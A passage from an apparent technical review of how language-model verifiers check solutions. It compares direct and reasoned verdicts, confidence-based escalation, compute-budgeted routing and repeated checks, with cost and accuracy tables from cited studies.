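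Only a better verifier can raise that ceiling. If it accepted every correct solution but still accepted 10% of wrong ones, the ceiling would be 53%. If instead it accepted only 1% of wrong ones, the ceiling would be 87%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) makes the same point more generally: with many candidates, a verifier can miss some correct ones as long as its acceptances are reliable. Reasoned checks are therefore most likely to be worth the extra computation on hard problems if they catch wrong solutions that a direct verdict would accept.

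The same arithmetic applies when a verifier filters training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a model needs before one passes the verifier, the more likely that pass is a mistake. Sampling until something passes therefore uses the most compute on the problems where the result is least reliable. For example, if a verifier wrongly accepts 2% of wrong solutions and only one attempt in 40 passes, about 80% of the accepted solutions are wrong.

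### Direct scores that are not cheap

Montgomery and colleagues' direct scores took almost no compute because a small verifier was scoring a large model's solutions. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the opposite arrangement in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, using a 1.5-billion-parameter solver and a 7-billion-parameter verifier. The verifier scores each step of a solution without generating any text.

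Their own method uses the scores while the solver is still writing. The solver proposes a next step, and two numbers between 0 and 1 determine whether to keep it. V estimates whether the step is correct, and Q estimates whether the solution can still reach the right answer from there. The method keeps the step with probability:

(V × Q)^α

If V is 0.9 and Q is 0.8, the chance of keeping the step is 72% at α = 1 and 19% at α = 5. Q matters because a step can be correct and still make no progress, for instance by restating the problem. After five rejections, the method chooses among the rejected steps, favouring the better ones. It generates five solutions this way and takes a majority vote.

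The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and logic. A trillion operations is 10¹².

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 47.9% | 587 | 2.1 |
| Self-consistency, 5 solutions | 53.0% | 2,928 | 9.1 |
| Self-consistency, 25 solutions | 56.2% | 14,778 | 44.6 |
| Weighted vote, 5 solutions | 54.5% | 2,964 | 52.0 |
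| Weighted vote, 25 solutions | 59.4% | 14,791 | 253.1 |
| Beam search on step scores | 46.0% | 19,837 | 338.9 |
| Verifier-Guided, α = 1 | 59.5% | 10,138 | 194.5 |
| Verifier-Guided, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 | 290.2 |

The weighted vote over 25 solutions generates as many tokens as the plain vote but requires nearly six times as many operations, because the larger verifier has to process all the text.

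The weighted vote over five solutions from a small solver used slightly more computation than the plain vote over 25 and was less accurate on four of the five benchmarks. It was more accurate on MATH, at 78.0% against 76.5%, because the verifier's training data came from MATH problems.

Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency made better use of the same kind of scores. At α = 1, it matched the weighted vote over 25 solutions with 23% less computation. At α = 10, it was 3.7 points more accurate but used 15% more computation. However, it requires training a separate predictor for Q, which the table's computation figures don't include.

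Beam search was less accurate overall than taking the solver's first solution, and it used about 160 times as much compute. It keeps only the highest-scoring partial solutions at every step, so inflated scores can mislead it at each one, whereas best-of-N uses scores only to choose among finished solutions. On MATH, where the problems were similar to the verifier's training data, beam search improved on a single solution by about seven points. The overall drop came mainly from other subjects, such as science, where accuracy fell from 56.0% to 44.8%.

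### Paying for the same check again

Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges to test whether repeated checks are worth paying for. He compared the verdict from one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority verdict from nine calls.

On MATH-500, nine calls raised the acceptance of correct solutions from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. Acceptance of wrong solutions grew proportionally more, so the extra calls did not help. For a third of the wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the same answer, and a majority vote cannot correct an error that most judges share.

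On GPQA, nine verification calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones. Final accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and by 4.8 with 64. But when each call used as much of the budget as a new candidate, always making nine calls left accuracy 3.8 points below the best division of the budget, averaged over budgets of different sizes, compared with 2.6 points below for always making one.

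Some systems that check proofs replace the majority vote with a different rule. The one in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) rejects a proof if any check finds an error. The paper calls this pessimistic verification, but it is unrelated to the rule of the same name above. If each check had a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw, at least one of 12 independent checks would notice it 98.6% of the time, while a majority of the 12 would rarely notice it. However, the rule also rejects more correct proofs. If each check wrongly objected to 3% of them, 12 independent checks would reject 31%.

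Their lower-compute version first checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. An obvious mistake takes one check to catch, and only proofs that pass are checked in smaller parts. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) also found that structured checking worked better than repeated checking. Its method breaks a solution into parts, proposes possible errors and then tests each one. At every token budget shown, it rejected at least as many wrong solutions as voting over repeated judgements did.

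### Recent comparisons at equal cost

Even the most elaborate checks do not easily outperform voting. Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a system that rewrites a solution as a series of justified steps, has language models judge each step, and then certifies the answer or declines to give one. On 100 GPQA questions, it certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right.

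The system wrote an average of 44,761 tokens per problem and read 71,628, compared with 5,284 written and 795 read for one ordinary attempt. Running the system on one problem therefore costs as much as about eight ordinary attempts if only written tokens count, 19 if all tokens count equally, and 11 if a written token costs four times as much as one read.

Gupta and colleagues took a vote among eight attempts at each question and accepted an answer only when enough attempts agreed. This produced answers to 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of those answers were right. The verifier's lead was 4.8 points, with a 95% interval from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment can't show which method was better. Voting with 30 attempts used 1.57 times as many tokens as the verifier. It produced answers to 41% of the questions, and 92.7% of those answers were right.

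Much of the verifier's budget went to work other than judging. In a separate test of 100 problems, 88 runs finished, and 52 of those ended before any judge saw the solution because the system couldn't put it into the required form. A formula based on the length of a check leaves out this waste.

A system can also use the extra computation for a longer first attempt. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that on mathematics this was among the best uses of computation it tested, while checking an existing solution was the best way to recover from errors. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, active checking lowered accuracy by 4.17 points. Voting over five answers raised it by 1.88 points but used about five times the tokens.

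All of these comparisons use problems with short final answers, which a program can group and count. Proofs have no such answer, so a majority vote isn't possible, and the alternative to checking is to trust a single attempt. Huang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro attempt the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with and without rounds of checking and revision. They counted six input tokens as one output token, in line with prices.

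| Method | Score out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 13 | 129,000 |
| Revision with 12 repeated checks | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Revision with progressively closer checks | 22 | 985,000 |

With six problems and one graded result per method, the scores are only a rough guide. Most of the gain came from one problem, where the score rose from 0 to 6 or 7. Closer checking cost nearly eight times as much as one attempt. The same budget could have produced about seven more unchecked proofs, but without a way to count votes, someone would have had to decide which of the eight to believe.

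## Choosing which cases get reasoning, and testing the choice

A system can take a direct verdict on every solution and ask for written reasoning only where the direct score leaves room for doubt. This works if the verdicts with uncertain scores are the ones likely to be wrong.

### Escalating uncertain verdicts

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability the verifier assigns to its verdict. A p(Yes) of 0.97 gives the verdict "correct" with confidence 0.97, and a p(Yes) of 0.10 gives "incorrect" with confidence 0.90. The system keeps every verdict whose confidence is above a threshold and sends the remaining solutions to a verifier that reasons, whose verdict replaces the original one.

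In a hypothetical example, direct verdicts take 10 tokens and are right 85% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time in the least certain fifth of cases. The system sends that fifth for reasoned verdicts, which take 1,000 tokens each and raise accuracy on those cases to 80%.

| Direct verdict | Solutions | Right without escalation | Right with escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 80 | 73 | 73 |
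| Uncertain | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| All | 100 | 85 | 89 |

The average cost is 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 210 tokens, and the gain in accuracy is:

share escalated × (reasoned accuracy − direct accuracy, both on the escalated cases) = 0.2 × (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.04

The formula doesn't include the accuracy of reasoned verdicts on the 80 confident cases, so a high overall accuracy for reasoned verdicts is weak evidence that escalation will help. Escalation also saves less money once input tokens are counted. It produces 21% as many output tokens as reasoning about every case, but with a 1,000-token prompt and output priced at four times input, it costs 41% as much.

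Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, tested escalation with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a probability for each label and writes no text. Uncertain cases went to GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, which cost 277 times as much per judgement. The judges had to pick the better of two responses. With the threshold fixed at 0.9 before the test, the results were:

| Benchmark | JEV alone | GPT-6 alone | With escalation | Sent to GPT-6 | Cost relative to GPT-6 alone |
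|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, 1,340 pairs | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, 270 pairs | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |

On RewardBench, the combination beat GPT-6 because the two judges made different mistakes and JEV's confidence was usually low when it was wrong. JudgeBench has harder questions about knowledge, logic, mathematics and code, so JEV's confidence was low far more often and escalation saved only a third of the cost. These figures show that escalation can work, but they can't show how much reasoning would add to a single model's verdicts, because JEV and GPT-6 are different models.

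### When the verifier is confidently wrong

In the invented example, seven of the 15 errors are among the 80 confident verdicts, which get no reasoning. Even if reasoning corrected every error in the other 20, accuracy would be only 93%. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, those 20 uncertain verdicts would contain only about three of the errors, and correcting them all would raise accuracy to just 88%.

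Escalation would miss the wrong streaming-bundle solution, which a direct verifier scored at 0.999, because a threshold strict enough to catch it would send almost everything for reasoning. The wrong solution about Carol's song scored 0.84, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent it for reasoning, though a single written check might still have passed it.

A developer can use the AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% means that confidence doesn't help tell them apart. For JEV, Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 84% on difficult pairs written in the same style, but 76% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Among verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9, 7.9% were wrong on those misleading pairs, compared with 1.5% when the right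 answer was more elaborate.

JEV's confidence was uninformative on one task, where it had to judge whether a free-text response contained made-up statements without a source to check it against. Its average confidence was 0.91, but it was right only 53.5% of the time. The AUROC was 49.8%, about chance, so no confidence threshold would make its verdicts reliable.

When the solver is strong, a verifier of mathematical solutions probably faces something like the elaborate wrong answers, since strong solvers' mistakes tend to come in consistent, well-written solutions. A second judge also can't correct errors it shares with the first. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors and repeated the other 15. Two modes of one model may well share more errors than JEV and GPT-6 do.

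### Setting the threshold

A judge's confidence of 0.9 rarely means a 90% chance of being right. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared judges' probabilities with how often the judges agreed with people about which of two chat responses was better. The average gap between confidence and agreement was 22 percentage points for GPT-4-turbo and 37 for the small model Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B's confidence was also slightly worse than chance at separating the judgements that matched people's from those that didn't (AUROC 46%). Prompting GPT-4-turbo five times with different examples of human judgements and averaging the probabilities cut its gap to under 10 points.

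The method sets a threshold by starting with the strictest value and lowering it step by step on a few hundred labelled cases. It stops before the upper confidence limit on the error rate exceeds the allowed maximum. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. A version that used the observed error rate without a confidence limit, and GPT-4-turbo as the only judge, met it in 47.5%. To keep the guarantee, the judges gave no verdict on 44% of the pairs.

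The same guarantee can fail when a judge chooses among more than two responses. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) reports that, as the number of candidates grows, higher confidence no longer reliably means less disagreement with people. The paper's solution is to split the decision into two stages and calibrate each one. A verifier that scores solutions one at a time avoids this problem unless the system then ranks the scores.

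Li and colleagues use a simpler rule that needs about 100 labelled cases from the task itself. For each case and each possible threshold, they record d = 1 if escalation gets the case right and the expensive judge alone gets it wrong, −1 for the reverse, and 0 otherwise. They then choose the cheapest threshold that satisfies:

average of d − 1.645 × s / √n ≥ −0.02

Here s is the standard deviation of d and n is the number of cases. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy, and the rule allows a loss of up to two percentage points. If escalation loses two cases in 100 and gains none, the average of d is exactly −0.02, but the pessimistic estimate is −0.043, so the threshold must be stricter.

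In simulations, the pessimistic rule lost more than two points in about 5% of trials, and in under 1% when each benchmark had its own threshold, compared with 40–50% for thresholds chosen from the plain average. In a live test on 570 new pairs, JEV alone scored 76.1% and GPT-6 scored 90.2%. The rule chose thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99 for the two sets of pairs. Escalation with these thresholds matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but it sent 74% of the pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost.

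### Routing before any verdict

A router decides from the text alone whether a case needs reasoning, so the system doesn't generate a direct verdict and then discard it. Zhang and colleagues built a router called RACER, motivated by their comparison of the two modes in *Reasoning Is Not Free*. It takes a numerical summary of the question and the two responses, and outputs the probability of using the reasoning mode.

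RACER's starting point is a budget. If a direct verdict costs 1, the router should maximise the share of right verdicts while keeping the average cost at or below a budget C. The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price, λ, on computation. The router then chooses reasoning when:

gain in the chance of a right verdict > λ × extra cost

At λ = 0.02, for example, reasoning that uses four more units than a direct verdict has to raise the chance of being right by more than eight percentage points.

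A router set to meet a compute budget on the training data may not meet it on later cases. A reasoned verdict took 3.4 times as much compute as a direct one on one of the training sets and 4.7 times as much on a test set. If the budget were an average of twice the compute of a direct verdict, the router could send about 42% of the training cases for reasoning. Sending the same share of the test cases would raise the average to about 2.5 times, a quarter over budget.

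RACER therefore prepares for the worst case among all distributions of data within a set distance of the training data. It measures distance by KL divergence, which grows as one distribution departs from another. Searching every such distribution sounds hopeless, but the worst one has a simple form: it contains the same training cases with different weights. With r = 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and c for cost, the weights are:

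- for accuracy, proportional to exp(−r / τ)
- for cost, proportional to exp(c / τ)

The constant τ sets how pessimistic the router is. At τ = 0.5, a case that the router gets wrong counts about 7.4 times as much as one it gets right. Expensive cases also count for more in the cost estimate.

Training alternates between updating the router and updating λ, the penalty on compute. In each round, RACER runs the current router on a batch of cases, records accuracy and compute use, and computes the weights. With λ fixed, it updates the router to raise weighted accuracy minus λ times weighted compute use, with a small bonus for keeping the choice random so that the router still tries both modes. It then adjusts λ, which should rise when compute use is over budget and fall when it is under. Zhang and colleagues prove that this process converges on a single best router under certain conditions, although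 a neural network like the one in their main experiments need not meet them exactly.

They compared RACER with three simpler routers on three benchmarks, using a budget of 4. Each cell gives accuracy and then average cost:

| Judge | RACER | RouterBench-KNN | RouteLLM-MF | M-IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 72.2%, 3.6 | 71.3%, 2.6 | 69.4%, 3.8 | 71.6%, 3.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.8%, 3.4 | 84.1%, 2.5 | 84.7%, 3.4 | 84.3%, 2.7 |
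| Qwen3-8B | 90.0%, 3.9 | 86.8%, 2.6 | 88.2%, 4.1 | 88.9%, 3.4 |

RACER beat the best alternative by 0.6 to 1.1 points. Some of that gain may come from using more of the budget, but with Qwen3-4B it beat RouteLLM-MF by 1.1 points using the same compute. On data like its training set, RACER was as accurate as reasoning about every case and used roughly half the compute.

When Zhang and colleagues made the router pessimistic only about compute use and tested it on cases that required more compute, it stayed within budget but was less accurate than the version without pessimism. Training the router, RACER, requires both direct and reasoned verdicts on 40,000 labelled pairs, so a developer with 100 labelled solutions can set an escalation threshold but cannot train RACER. The router has been tested only on pairs, not on single solutions.

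### Several fast checks before a slow one

Disagreement among repeated checks is another sign of uncertainty, and it can be measured even when the model gives no token probabilities. *Solve-Detect-Verify* (Zhong et al.) uses a verifier called FlexiVe, which first runs k fast checks of a whole solution. Each check names the first wrong step or reports that there is none. If enough checks agree, the system accepts the result. Otherwise, FlexiVe runs k/8 slow checks with full reasoning, or one if k is below eight.

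An ordinary model needs training before its fast checks are usable. Without training, only 39–56% of the errors that fast checks flagged in mathematical solutions were real. Zhong and colleagues trained FlexiVe by reinforcement learning on about 1,500 examples, rewarding it for locating the first error and penalizing it for writing at length about correct solutions.

The main measure is the F1 score on ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with the first wrong step marked. The score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. FlexiVe scored 79.7 when it started with 32 fast checks, 80.8 when it started with 128, and 86.3 when it skipped the fast checks and took a majority vote among 64 slow ones. Mixing the modes lowered the score by over five points. Fast checks also save less compute as their number grows. If each is 27 to 40 times shorter than a slow check,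 eight of them take 20–30% of the compute of a slow check, and 32 take about as much as one.

In the full system, the solver gets one chance to rewrite a solution that FlexiVe rejects. When FlexiVe started with eight fast checks, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 73.3% on AIME 2024 (five more problems out of 30) and from 43.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2025 (two more out of 30). On the 2024 problems, the system also used fewer tokens than the solver alone. These accuracy gains depend on the rewriting, so they don't measure the quality of the verdicts alone. On a set of Chinese olympiad problems, stopping early without verification lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 44.4%, and adding FlexiVe only brought it back to 55.5%.

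### Extra reasoning for complex claims

A system can also vary how many times it reasons. In *Think Right, Not More*, Chungkham and colleagues (2025) did this when fact-checking claims that contain numbers as true, false or conflicting. A language model reasons about a claim either once or ten times. When it reasons ten times, a separate trained verifier picks the best attempt.

A claim gets ten only if it looks complex. To define complexity, Chungkham and colleagues took training claims and noted which ones the model judged correctly without first breaking them into smaller questions. They called those simple and the rest complex. For a new claim, they compare the model's hidden states at each layer with typical patterns for the two groups, and the layers vote. The scores below are macro-F1, which averages performance over the three verdicts:

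| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One line of reasoning | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| Majority vote among ten | 46.2 | 45.1 |
| Best of ten for every claim | 53.2 | 49.2 |
| Best of ten for complex claims only | 53.9 | 51.0 |

Selective scaling ran 1.8 times faster than writing ten lines of reasoning for every claim and scored slightly higher. Most of the gain over a single line of reasoning came from the trained verifier, since taking a majority vote over the same ten lines hardly helped Llama and hurt GPT-4o-mini.

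An example from Chungkham and colleagues shows why a vote can fail. The claim is that money sent home by Kenyans abroad exceeded 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source gives that figure and another gives 3,718 million US dollars, which is about the same amount. The model treated the two figures as a contradiction and answered "conflicting". Chungkham and colleagues found this kind of drift in about 34% of 100 sampled claims. All four methods in the table reason before the verdict, so the experiment can help decide how much reasoning to use but not whether a direct verdict would be good enough.

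### Checks within a single chain of thought

Models that reason at length repeatedly check their own work, writing "Wait" or "let me check" and redoing a calculation before carrying on. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, studied these rechecks in four reasoning models on competition mathematics, using GPT-5 to label each step. Steps in which the model examined its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result rather than changing the approach. Between 85% and 95% of the rechecks confirmed what the model had already written.

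A model should still check its work. If one in ten rechecks repairs something, a solution with 20 rechecks contains two repairs. When Long and colleagues suppressed every recheck they detected, the output became 11–13% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points in the three models they tested this way.

Suppressing rechecks selectively worked better. A small classifier detects the start of a recheck, and the system looks up the 30 most similar past rechecks in a store of 10,000. If more than 80% of those were unnecessary, it inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking. This shortened the output by 8–9%, a modest saving for the added complexity. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, with changes of up to four points on individual contests.

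*VeriThinker* instead trains the model on about 340,000 problems with solutions, teaching it to reply with one fixed sentence if the solution is correct and another if it is incorrect. Although this training doesn't directly target shorter reasoning, the model's reasoning on new problems became much shorter. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average length on MATH-500 fell from 3,791 tokens to 2,125, while accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%. On AIME 2025, length fell from 14,321 tokens to 10,287 and accuracy rose from 38.7% to 40.8%.

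Further experiments support the explanation that the model had become better at telling when a check was worthwhile. Swapping the two sentences, or replacing them with "North" and "South", gave similar results, but assigning them at random did not shorten the reasoning. Training also made the model much less likely to write "Wait" after correct work and slightly more likely to write it after a planted error such as 3 × 7 = 27.

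The trained models also give direct verdicts on other models' solutions. On GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their accuracy was 93.9–95.5%, but 95.6% of the solutions were correct, so a program that accepted everything would have scored at least as well. The precision and recall reported for the best model, which has 14 billion parameters, imply that it accepted about 97% of the correct solutions and rejected about 70% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts were still useful.

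*VeriThinker* uses direct verdicts to decide which problems get long reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes a short solution, and the trained 7-billion-parameter model gives a direct verdict on it, reasoning at length only if it rejects the solution. On MATH-500, long reasoning ran on 14.6% of problems. The system handled problems 4.2 times as fast as the reasoning model alone, with an accuracy of 93.4% compared with 94.0%. The speed-up would shrink on harder problems, where the short solutions fail more often.

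### Testing the choice on one's own task

Published results come from particular models and prompts, so a developer choosing a mode should run their own comparison. The basic design keeps the model and wording fixed and switches only the thinking mode. *SLMJury* also changed the prompt, the token limit and sometimes the sampling, which makes it harder to tell how much of the difference in its results came from reasoning. Some models keep reasoning when told not to, so the developer should also count the tokens generated before the verdict in each mode.

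The test needs labelled solutions from the solver that the system will use, including plenty of wrong ones. Some labels may themselves be wrong. Li and colleagues report that when a person re-examined 26 answers that both JEV and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged in one benchmark, the evidence did not support the label in 24 of them. Checking the labels of all cases on which the two modes disagree takes little time, and those cases determine which mode scores higher. The person checking should not know which mode gave which verdict.

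For each mode, the developer should record:

- **Both error rates.** The share of correct solutions rejected and the share of wrong solutions accepted can move in opposite directions.
- **Missing verdicts.** Truncated and unreadable outputs count as errors, with their number reported separately. In the JEV study, the model Qwen3.6 27B returned no valid answer to 174 of 5,172 requests.
- **Results at several token limits.** Limits of 64, 256, 1,024 and 8,192 tokens would show whether a short comparison or calculation brings most of the benefit.
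- **The accuracy of the answer finally selected.** Better verdicts are worth nothing if the system picks the same candidates. Both modes should choose from the same pools of solutions.
- **Total tokens.** This includes prompts, hidden thinking and failed calls. The direct mode should also get a run in which it spends what it saves on extra candidates.

It helps to know how much verdicts vary when the case stays the same. JEV changed none of its decisions when Li and colleagues repeated 96 requests, but it changed four of 48 when they reworded the instructions. A difference between modes isn't worth acting on if it is smaller than the difference between two reasonable wordings. Any escalation threshold also needs a final test on fresh cases, because a threshold looks better on the data used to choose it.

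### A paired test

Both modes judge the same solutions, so only the cases where they disagree affect which is more accurate. Suppose a developer tests 500 solutions and the modes disagree on 65, with the reasoned verdict right in 40 of those cases and the direct verdict right in 25. Reasoning then judges 15 more solutions correctly, an accuracy gain of three percentage points.

If neither mode were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25, in either direction, is:

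p = 2 × P(at least 40 heads in 65 tosses) ≈ 0.08

This result isn't statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to 6.1 points, so reasoning might add nothing or a good deal. If the same pattern held in 1,000 solutions, with a split of 80 to 50, p would be about 0.01. The developer has to choose the size of the test beforehand, because adding cases until p drops below 0.05 will eventually make a meaningless difference look real.

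The same 65 cases may contain a clearer result. Suppose 350 of the 500 solutions are correct and 150 are wrong, and the disagreements divide like this:

| Solutions | Only reasoning right | Only direct right | Effect of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 correct | 6 | 22 | True positive rate falls by 4.6 points |
| 150 wrong | 34 | 3 | True negative rate rises by 20.7 points |

Tested separately, the fall has a p-value of about 0.004 and the rise has a p-value far below 0.001. Reasoning has made this verifier much stricter, though the change is barely visible in its overall accuracy. A developer filtering training data would probably want a stricter verifier, but one searching for a rare correct solution might not.

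The coin-toss calculation assumes that the cases are independent. Ten solutions to the same problem are not, because a single error in interpreting the problem may lead the verifier to misjudge all ten. The developer can use one solution per problem, or resample whole problems when estimating the uncertainty.

### Which mode to try first

Before any test, it helps to ask whether the verifier can read the verdict off the text or has to work something out. Li and colleagues found that JEV came within about two points of GPT-6 on chat quality, on refusals, and on whether supplied evidence supported an answer. It trailed by 13 points on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. The subject alone was a poor guide, since both judges were nearly perfect at choosing between programs when the bug was visible in the text, but JEV fell 21 points behind on programming problems that required tracing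 what the code did.

| Feature of the task | Try first |
|---|---|
| The prompt includes a reference answer that is easy to compare | Direct verdict, from a trained verifier if possible |
| The supplied text settles the question | Direct verdict |
| The verdict needs calculation or tracing, and there is no reference | Reasoned verdict |
| Difficulty varies, and low confidence reliably signals errors | Direct verdict, with escalation below a tested threshold |
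| There are many candidates with short final answers, and the budget is small | Small direct verifier, with its scores weighting a vote |
| The task is a proof, with no final answer to vote on | Reasoned verdict, with closer checks of each part |
| The verifier lacks a fact that it needs | Supply the evidence before choosing a mode |
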